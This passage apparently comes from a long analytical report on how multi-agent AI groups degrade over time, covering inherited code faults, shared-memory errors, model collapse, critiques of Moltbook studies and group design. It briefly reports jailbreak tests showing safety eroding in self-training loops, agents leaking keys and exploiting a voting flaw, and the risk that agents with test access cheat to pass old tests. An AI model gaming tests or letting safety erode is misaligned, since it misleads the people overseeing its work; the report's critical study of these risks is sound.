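|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
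| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

So an agent began with something already broken about two thirds of the time, and in those cases it almost never left everything working. The 1.9% figure is low partly because an agent that inherits a failure must repair it to count as successful. The agents also never saw the tests and weren't told to look for old failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they could have repaired faults they knew about.

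But the faults also interfered with new work. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting its input into lines. It reused that code in the next change and failed, but it completed the same task when it started from the developers' version.

In 28% of the inherited failures, the previous session had produced no usable change, so the next session began with an unfinished job. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong answers, and in 26%, a name was missing or a function expected different inputs.

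### Broken behaviour or untidy code

Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from these inherited failures rather than from code that is harder to work with. The table supports the claim about inherited failures well. Where the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Their own code could even help. If an earlier change had already reached functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to succeed only on its own code, and it used fewer tokens.

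The evidence for the second part is weaker. Pan and colleagues say they can rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point when the inherited code passes its tests, but that applies to their combined measure of success. For the new task alone, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so untidy code could still do some harm. The sequences also stop after three changes, and the developers' versions of those changes had a median length of 17 lines. A main function that grows to 240 lines might become a problem later.

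The CodeThread results seem to conflict with this conclusion, because all the agents' code in those experiments passed its tests, yet other agents still failed more often when working on it. The likely explanation is that the tests covered only some of the code's behaviour. Patel and colleagues examined 405 of the tasks where the human and agent versions of the code led to different results. The length and complexity of the agent's first change did not predict which version would do better. A change in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors did predict this, multiplying by 1.83 the odds that only the human version would lead to success rather than only the agent's.

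Suppose the clinic's function for finding a patient stops with an error if the date of birth is missing. An agent rewrites it to return an empty record instead, and no test covers the case. The next agent writes a booking page that relies on the error, and the page books an appointment with no patient attached, even though both agents' code might look tidy.

This accounts for only part of the CodeThread gap. Together, the factors that Patel and colleagues measured explain little of the variation between tasks, and an AI judge traced the failed test to a change in input or error handling in about a fifth of the cases it examined. The models were also older than those in SWE-Maintain. Still, neither study found that the usual measures of untidiness predicted failure. Over two or three changes, broken or altered behaviour, which tests only partly catch, seems to do more damage than long functions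 and repeated lines.

In both studies, a model built on its own code, so the results don't show whether agents do better or worse with code from a different model.

### Many agents in the same files

When many agents work at once, they may have trouble getting changes into the shared code. Anthropic had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers, using a shared forum and repository. Merged changes fell as the groups grew, most steeply with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes and finished dealing with few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

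To find out whether agents were working together, Anthropic measured how much of the code around each agent's own work came from others. It took the proportion of each file that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger share. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%.

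Among the newer models, only Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview had agents that kept to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean that a group has resolved its conflicts or that it has avoided them, and an operator needs to measure file sharing as well as the merge rate to distinguish the two.

Working in separate files protects an agent from other agents' shortcuts, but their code still has to work together. All the groups made poor games with confusing interfaces. The older groups' low merge rates are better evidence that work was wasted than that the program got worse, because abandoned changes never reach the shared version.

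### What developers saw in long runs

Developers who ran agents for weeks or months describe problems similar to those in the benchmarks. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports on an OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, all of which Codex agents wrote over five months. The agents copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so the code drifted. The team's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down rules for the code and had other agents search for violations and fix them on a regular schedule.

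The team's instructions for agents also became outdated. At first, they were all in one large file, which filled up with old rules, and agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. An outdated instruction can do more damage than an outdated function, because agents may read it in every new session and no test fails when it becomes wrong.

Carlini found that the agents building the C compiler often rewrote functions that the program already had, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working on different bugs by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler.

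Lin's browser project remains the best evidence that shared code doesn't have to decay, because its error rate stayed low and steady. When Lin required every change to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole group, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin then allowed some errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them, and suggests a final repair pass before any release.

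A project can have a steady error rate and still have a poor foundation. An early, simpler version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. Fortune (2026) called the later browser "buggy and incomplete", though Lin had not intended it for outside use.

The faster a group of agents changes code, the less time there is for repairs. According to The Decoder, a newer group of Cursor's agents reached 1,000 changes a second, and the company had to write its own version-control system to handle them. If a group kept up that rate, about 86 million changes would build up between nightly clean-ups.

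None of these accounts includes a comparison run, so it's unclear how much of the trouble came from contact between agents and how much from the size of the programs. Lopopolo's account is the most suggestive of contact, because agents that copy patterns from the repository can influence one another through the files.

### Mistakes in stored memory

Many agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks and look up similar ones when they start a new task. A wrong answer in that memory can cause errors in later tasks that use it, much as a faulty function can cause errors in code that depends on it.

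Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The team compared four rules for what to add to the memory:

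| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that a comparison with the key approved | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. To check that the mistakes caused the harm, the team let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and with the less selective storage rules the advantage kept growing as the agent worked.

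Deleting bad examples helped if the agent could recognise them. One rule removed an example once the agent had used it several times with poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were graded against the answer key, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when an AI judge graded them, probably because the judge's mistakes led the agent to delete good examples.

These agents worked alone. In a group with a shared memory, all the other agents could read one agent's mistake, and the earlier experiment with teams of six showed that agents readily repeat a false claim when they have no other source.

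An error can also return after someone deletes it. Say a clinic agent stores the rule "If an appointment appears an hour late, subtract an hour." Other agents follow it for several days, and the shared memory records what they did. The operator then deletes the rule but leaves those records. Another agent reads them, sees that an hour was subtracted from many appointments, and writes the same rule again.

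Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in simulation and with three models. Averaging the nine combinations gives these success rates:

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a basic agent) | 40.6% |
| Records of what happened | 53.5% |
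| Rules and summaries drawn from the records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with new advice for each task that the agent then discarded | 59.9% |

Adding rules to the raw records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. On average, any memory was better than none, so the paper's title overstates the case against memory. The method in the last row also learned from past results which kind of advice to write, if any, which may explain some of its advantage.

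The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier rules and later ones, which fit their explanation but don't prove it. Their method also leaves part of the loop in place, because discarded advice still affects the actions that are recorded. An operator who deletes a bad rule should therefore also look for the records it influenced.

### Warning signs and a test before each handover

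The clearest warning sign is an old test that used to pass and now fails. Other signs appear in the code itself. A function may get longer with nearly every change, the same calculation may appear in several places, or agents may work around a faulty function instead of fixing it, as the clinic agents did with the time zones. In shared memory, a warning sign is an entry that agents often retrieve just before they fail.

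Rising cost is a less reliable sign that code has become harder to build on. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, but the programs were growing too. Pan and colleagues found that inherited faults made agents fail more often, but when an agent succeeded on both versions of the code, it used only about 3% more tokens on its own version.

The most useful check is to rerun all earlier tests before each handover, including tests of features unrelated to the latest task. If a test that passed at the last handover now fails, the agent repairs the fault or withdraws its change. If it can do neither, it lists the failing test in its notes so that the next agent, unlike those in SWE-Maintain, knows about the problem. In a group as large as Lin's, where stopping for every error would delay too much work, the operator can run the full set of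 tests on regular snapshots and have agents start new work only from a snapshot that passes.

The tests need to include missing and invalid inputs, because agents' code differed most clearly from people's on those inputs in the CodeThread experiments. The tests also need to be inaccessible to the agents, or an agent could make an old test pass with a cheat that others then copy. The operator can check a shared memory in the same way, by running probe tasks with known answers whenever the memory has changed substantially.

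If old tests are already failing, the operator can check how much the faults behind them affect new work by running a comparison like the one for the clinic group. A programmer repairs only those faults in a copy of the repository, and fresh agents attempt the same new tasks on the original and on the copy. If they do no better on the copy, a general cleanup is worth trying next, on a second copy.

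## Groups that learn from their own output

The damage described so far was in the clinic group's files, messages and contexts. The model behind the agents never changed, so a fresh session with clean files would have removed most of the damage. Suppose the operator starts retraining the model on the group's own work. Every Sunday, a program collects the week's merged changes and posts, the agents vote out the ones they think are poor, and the model trains on the rest. On Monday, the retrained model runs all eight agents, and their work becomes the next Sunday's training data.

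Groups that learn from their own output work in a closed loop. Agents produce data, the group filters it, and training on that data updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The group can also save its output in a memory, where wrong answers can do harm without any training. Weights are harder to repair than a memory because nobody can delete an individual mistake from them.

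The filter offers limited protection when the agents run it themselves, because they let through any mistake they can't recognise. Some influences don't show in the text at all. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments in which a model with a preference for owls wrote data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data picked up the preference. This happened even when the data was filtered, but only when both models came from the same base model, as they normally do in a group that retrains itself.

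### Model collapse

The best-known work on such loops concerns single models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output and gradually reflects the original data less accurately. The main source of error is that a finite sample leaves out rare cases. Imperfect training and models that are too simple for their data add to it.

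Imagine a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. One in 1,000 of the clinic agents' actions is a refusal to merge a change that would expose patients' records, and each round of training uses 1,000 actions. The chance that a sample contains no refusals is 0.999 to the 1,000th power, or 37%. If that happens, the next model never refuses, and the behaviour can't come back. If the sample happens to contain two refusals, the next model refuses twice as often. Over repeated rounds, the chance that refusals have disappeared for good grows:

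| Rounds of training | Chance that refusals have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 91% |

Averaged over many such loops, refusals still make up one action in 1,000, because in a few loops they become much more common. Eventually every loop settles on a single behaviour. The chance that a given behaviour survives equals its share of the original data.

Real language models also have the other two kinds of error. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-125m, on a standard set of texts and had it continue each passage. They then trained each new generation on the previous generation's continuations. Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture, while the fifth generation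 wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The models also became worse at predicting the original kind of text, although they still did far better than a model that hadn't been trained on it. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that most such experiments threw away the old data after every round. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set as large as the original. Error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old stories were kept as well.

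Accumulation also makes the training set larger, but that explains only part of the difference. When the team trained each model only on the previous model's stories and increased their number at the same rate, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the benefit came from a fixed starting point, not from human authorship.

The team explained the result with linear regression, where each model fits a simple numerical relationship and then generates noisy data for the next. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates, the data from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. The table gives approximate errors as multiples of the first model's error.

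| Rounds | New data replaces old | Growing set from the latest model only | All data accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation worked less well for models that generated pictures of faces. Their error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Researchers now broadly agree that replacing all the data is harmful and that keeping the original data helps. They disagree about how much it helps, partly because they mean different things by collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. The model's error doubled and then levelled off, and only one team counted a rise that stops as collapse.

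Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 reply, expect no catastrophic loss of performance in large models. They expect some rare data to disappear but say it is unclear how much. *Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both views can be right, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

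Later work has added conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed share is not enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain technical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

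An operator who trains each new version of the clinic group only on last week's logs replaces all the training data every Sunday, which is the worst case in these experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because developers don't delete the web's existing text after training a model. That argument fits companies that train on web text, but not the clinic group.

### The argument that safety must disappear

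Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* to argue that a society of agents can't continually improve itself, remain isolated from people and stay safe all at once.

Their argument compares two probability distributions over everything the agents might write. One, π*, is the distribution that human values would call for. The other, *P*ₜ, is what the group produces in round *t*. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

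D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. It is zero when the distributions match, and it becomes large when the group almost never produces an output that is likely under π*.

The argument begins with isolation. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents in round *t*. A group is isolated if its next state depends only on its current one, so that no new information about π* enters. The data-processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela also used in their case for single agents, then gives

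I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where *I* is again mutual information. In other words, the group can't learn more about human values from its own output than it already knew.

A finite sample can miss rare behaviour. A behaviour with probability *p* is missing from *N* samples with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which gives the 37% for the clinic's refusals. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a behaviour nor anything close to it appears in the training data, training lowers its expected probability by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. Under this assumption, rare safe behaviour would fade. Either unsafe behaviour would replace it or the group would fall back on a few safe responses, and the divergence from π* would grow in both cases.

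### Where the proof falls short

The inequality shows that information about human values can't rise, but it could stay the same. The clinic agents could learn a new programming language from their own work without handling patients' records any differently. An agent can know a rule perfectly and still break it, so having information about values doesn't guarantee good conduct. The argument also doesn't specify a range of possible values for π*. Without one, the inequality is trivial, because mutual information with a fixed target is always zero.

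The decline therefore depends on the assumption about training, which Wang and colleagues do not test. The assumption is plausible for some behaviours, but language models generalise, so examples of refusing to reveal patients' addresses may also preserve the refusal to reveal their diagnoses. The assumption allows for this by counting similar examples, but nobody has measured how similar they must be. It also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. In the perfect copying model, gains in the other rounds exactly balance the losses in these rounds on average.

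Sample size also affects how often rare behaviours go missing. If the clinic trained on 10,000 actions a week instead of 1,000, a behaviour with probability 0.001 would be missing from only about 0.005% of samples.

Random loss also does not favour harmful behaviour, because rare unsafe actions vanish in the same way as rare safe ones. If 99% of a group's actions are safe and its model copies frequencies perfectly, the loop has a 99% chance of ending with a safe action repeated forever. An operator would probably call such a group useless rather than dangerous, but it would still be less safe by Wang and colleagues' measure, because it would have lost the variety of safe responses in π*.

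The paper proves only that isolated groups "typically" become less safe once some safe behaviours have become very rare. The proof does not support the abstract's claim that combining isolation, self-improvement and constant safety is "impossible", or the title's claim that safety is "always vanishing".

An isolated group could also keep a frozen copy of its first version. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, used linear regression and a broader class of statistical methods to analyse models that train on one another's output. They count a model that never updates as a stable source, even if it was trained on real data only once. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from, directly or indirectly, has a path back to a stable source. A group that always took a fixed share of its training data from the frozen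 copy would meet this condition without new outside information.

Under Wang and colleagues' update rule, every agent retrains in every round, so no member can stay frozen. But one remedy they propose is to compare the group with its original model at intervals and undo changes that have drifted too far. This also needs nothing from outside the group, as long as the group has saved the original model.

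Wu and colleagues also show how a closed loop can harm models outside it. In one example, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data is real. In another example, a stable model starts to learn from one of its own students, and this one new connection causes every model in training to collapse.

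These results describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so the clinic's operator can't use them to work out how many Sundays of retraining are safe. But they do give the operator a reason to check whether any outside data comes from another group that trains on its own output.

### Interaction or self-training

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds, both using the small model Qwen3-8B. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned from answering them, and the results were then used to train the question writer. In the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others each round, and a summary of the discussion was added to a memory.

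After each round, the team tried to jailbreak the agents with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions about common misconceptions and other topics. In the first system, more attacks succeeded as the rounds went on, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the second system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell more steeply.

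These are real declines on the stated measures, but a starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already drew quite harmful answers before the loop began. More importantly, Wang and colleagues report no comparison without interaction, so the experiments can't show that the agents made one another worse. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can weaken its safety training even when no group is involved. The harmfulness scale comes from a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues on that problem. In the second system, agents had more text to read, which could also have lowered their scores.

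A better experiment would add a single agent that trains on its own output, with the same amount of data and the same number of updates. Another version could train on human-written text of the same length to measure how much harm comes from fine-tuning alone.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, came closer to separating the two causes and found that contact between models could help. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models over ten rounds. Each model first trained on a different part of the same text. In each round, the models wrote new text, which a program pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them for the next round of training.

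The single model did best at first but then deteriorated sharply, while the group of 16 started poorly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. With larger models, the single model deteriorated more and 16 became the best group size. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round helped, especially the single model, but hardly changed which group size was best.

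The single model's decline shows that self-training can do damage without any partner. But the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of contact, because the total amount of text was fixed and each of the 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of it. When the text is poor, training on less of it may do less harm. Hodel and West report further analyses in which the amount of data could not fully explain the result. Their main experiment did not include 16 models that each trained only on their own output, with the same amount of text per model.

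For training purposes, the clinic's eight agents are also much closer to Hodel and West's single model than to a group of eight. They all run on one model, which the operator retrains once a week on everything they produce.

### Moltbook as evidence from the field

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a website resembling Reddit that opened in late January 2026. People can't post there directly, but their AI agents can post, comment and vote. Wang and colleagues call it a closed ecosystem and describe agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism, discussing destroying civilisation, repeatedly giving the same compliment and proposing a compressed language for machines.

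The cases illustrate ways a conversation between agents can go wrong, but not how common these problems are or whether they increased. Some also support the argument less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. In one, an agent posted what appeared to be a secret access key, and others correctly told it to replace the key and warned against using it. None of the cases involves training a model on the posts, the step the theory depends on.

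*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents on Moltbook. Posting rose and fell with business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were prompting many of the agents. About 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or names that followed a pattern. The largest operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names. New instructions and participants kept arriving from outside, so Moltbook was not a closed loop.

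The agents also influenced one another less than the volume of posts suggests. Almost 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and among pairs of agents that interacted, only 4.1% did so in both directions. Wang and colleagues write that Crustafarianism became an identity shared by the whole community, but Zhang and colleagues counted 51 subscribers to its main forum, or about one agent in 500.

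Zhang and colleagues found that the average sentiment of posts fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. Existing agents may have become less positive, but thousands of new agents also joined during this time. Newcomers who wrote more neutral or negative posts would have lowered the average even if no existing agent had changed. Tracking the same agents throughout would help to separate these explanations.

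Other trends don't fit a steady loss of safety. The share of content that a pattern-matching program classed as an attack reached 20% on the second day, then quickly settled at about 4%. Posts in favour of humans outnumbered posts against them by 21 to one.

Attack posts received about six times the average score of other posts, so the ranking system may have rewarded bad conduct. But the scores are hard to trust. The top post, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had over 730,000 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the data. Another post included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

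### Training on Moltbook posts

Moltbook's posts could still harm models that train on them later. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested one step of that process in *The Moltbook Files*. They collected 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them at three strengths. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of Reddit posts, since they assumed most authors there were human. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on the truthfulness test that Wang and colleagues also used.

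| Strength of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

The Reddit comparison weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence that text written by agents makes models less truthful. At high training strength, Reddit text lowered scores by about 15 points, compared with 18 for Moltbook text, and at low strength it did slightly more harm than Moltbook text. Only the Moltbook scores kept falling as training got stronger, which could be an early sign of an additional effect, but the final gap is 2.7 points, and with 817 questions chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

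An AI judge scored the original model's alignment at 93 out of 100, based on its answers to a set of open questions. The lowest score after training on Moltbook was 80, and the lowest after training on Reddit was 75, both with wide margins of error. Brach and colleagues conclude that training on Moltbook is, on average, about as dangerous as training on other unfiltered social media.

They are more concerned about rare content. Agents had posted passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, and a model that trains on raw posts might memorise some of them. The site also linked to itself more than to any other site, which could lead programs that gather training data to collect more of its content.

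The experiment covers only one model and one round of training, and the harm might build up if later models were trained on the output of earlier ones. It still gives the clinic's operator a test to run if the retrained model does worse on Monday's probes. The operator can train another copy of the previous version on the same amount of human-written code and posts. If that copy declines just as much, the retraining itself is probably the cause, and better filtering of the agents' work is unlikely to solve the problem.

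## Designing and maintaining a group that keeps its quality

Some groups of agents work for a long time without getting worse, and an operator can copy parts of their design. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, 45 agents reviewed one another's finds, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each. The group found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate over 27 million tokens. Agents presumably find the easiest flaws first, so the group may even have been improving.

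It is less clear how much the forum helped. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and a set of independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Inside those directories, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a group whose members depend on each other much more. Nine agents try to improve one program. Three propose experiments and six run them, always starting from the best version so far, called the champion. All nine can read a log of results, a list of dead ends, and a forum where agents criticise proposals before anyone runs them. On one task, each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its error in predicting text.

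The group and a single agent both started from the best program the group had found in 50 experiments. The group accepted seven more improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the error from 0.9777 to 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100. However, one of the seven was only a new measurement of the program they started from, and the group used more tokens. When both started from the original program instead, the group's lead after 50 experiments was 0.0013, small enough to be chance.

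Agents can also learn how to work together. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), one member of a three-model team studied transcripts of the team's attempts at 15 competition problems and proposed rules for who speaks when, who checks what and how the team combines its results. The team kept up to ten sets of rules that worked well and applied them unchanged to new problems. Another team did the same with 25 science questions.

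| Method | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary debate | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| Copies of one model, using the learned rules | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| One agent playing every role, with similar compute | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three models, using the learned rules | 66.7% | 72.8% |

On one problem, all three models began with a wrong answer. One had the right method but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the correction. Each problem was separate, so these results don't show that a team would maintain its quality over a week of connected work.

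All three projects used something other than the agents' agreement to decide which work to keep. The flaw-finders had an arbiter, Gao's group had a measured score, and Pappu's teams chose their rules using problems with known answers. The flaw-finders' work was also separable. Pappu and colleagues found that teams tended to gain more over their best member on sets of problems where outside models could more reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight sets). In the earlier toy model of a shared record, separable work reduces copying, and a good check makes repair more likely.

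### Whether to use a group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models and the same total compute. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a group, worst to best |
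|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Financial analysis splits up well among agents, because one can read company filings while others follow the news or study operations. Crafting doesn't split up well: a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while groups turned those steps into separate jobs and used much of their budget on messages about them.

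Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is uncertain. A single agent's success rate is well above it on office tasks, yet the best kind of group still helped a little. The rate is below it on command-line tasks, but adding agents hardly helped there. The calculation also uses an estimated effect of group size that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that groups help less when a single agent is already good is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The finding is still a good reason to measure a single agent's performance first.

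Later tests with matched budgets, such as Tran and Kiela's, are also a reason for caution about using groups. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single-agent methods that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. In one of those studies, accuracy was 67.0% for single attempts, 71.5% after two rounds of debate, and 74.7% for a simple vote over five separate attempts.

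An operator who always avoids groups will get worse results on work like the financial analysis, where the best kind of group succeeded 63.1% of the time. At the clinic, a group is probably a good fit for auditing 15 separate parts of the program, but probably not for redesigning the calendar, where the steps must follow a strict order.

### How many agents

Gao and colleagues ran their system with four group sizes. Higher scores are better on the two biomedical tasks, and lower scores are better for model training.

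| Agents | Drug safety | Protein binding | Error in model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 0.867 | 0.670 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 0.843 | 0.506 | 0.9821 |

Fourteen agents were never the best choice, and on protein binding they did worse than a single agent, which scored 0.593. But two agents would have been a poor choice for drug safety. The table shows one run for each size, so only the large differences mean much.

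Coordination also uses a growing share of the budget as a group gets larger. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the group's size to the power of 1.7, so doubling the agents more than triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent has less left for its own work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had around eight agents. This finding covers only token use, and eight agents still used more tokens in total than four.

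These numbers don't set a general limit, since 45 agents worked well when they could search for flaws separately. Gao and colleagues recommend testing several group sizes in a small trial, then choosing the smallest size beyond which results or the variety of proposals stop improving. Their signs that a group is too large are duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends, and more messages without more progress. If the group will run for weeks, the trial also has to last long enough for agents to start building on each other's mistakes.

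### Who sees whose work, and when

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for groups whose agents talked directly to one another and 46.3% for groups with a coordinator. Groups whose agents worked in isolation succeeded 37.0% of the time, but this is not a fair test of working apart, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

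The paper also reports that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times and groups with a coordinator only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Isolated agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents did.

Agents seem to need a way to challenge each other's results. Gao and colleagues tested their system on four tasks, removing one part at a time. On two of the tasks, agents that could see each other's results but not comment on them did worse than agents with no contact. On predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood, the scores were 0.714 without comments, 0.784 without contact and 0.873 with the full system. On a task about communication between cells, however, the version without contact did far worse than any other (0.435, against 0.924 for the full system).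 These are also single runs, but they suggest that a board without replies could be a bad compromise.

A hierarchy limits how far errors spread, but it also loses information. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models a tree of agents in which each summarises its findings for the agent above. With *N* findings and *k* layers, the number that reach the top is

Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N^(1−δ)

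where *C* is the chance that a lone finding survives a summary, μ is the chance that an agent understands its assignment, and δ measures how quickly findings crowd one another out. The paper's estimates are 0.571 for *C* and 0.939 for μ, so each extra layer would keep only about 54% of the findings. In return, the top agent reads far less. With 400 findings and two layers, it reads 20 summaries instead of 400 findings, and most errors disappear with the short-lived agents that made them.

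The loss is probably smaller than 46% in practice. The estimate of *C* comes from agents that received a single search result, and a result counted as lost if the agent's next message didn't mention it. An agent might ignore a search result because it was irrelevant, whereas a worker has already done some selection before it reports. The trade-off is still plausible, and implies that the clinic's operator should add a layer only when the coordinator has too much to read. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns of the same loss, because if one worker finds something that another needs, the coordinator has to notice the connection and pass it on.

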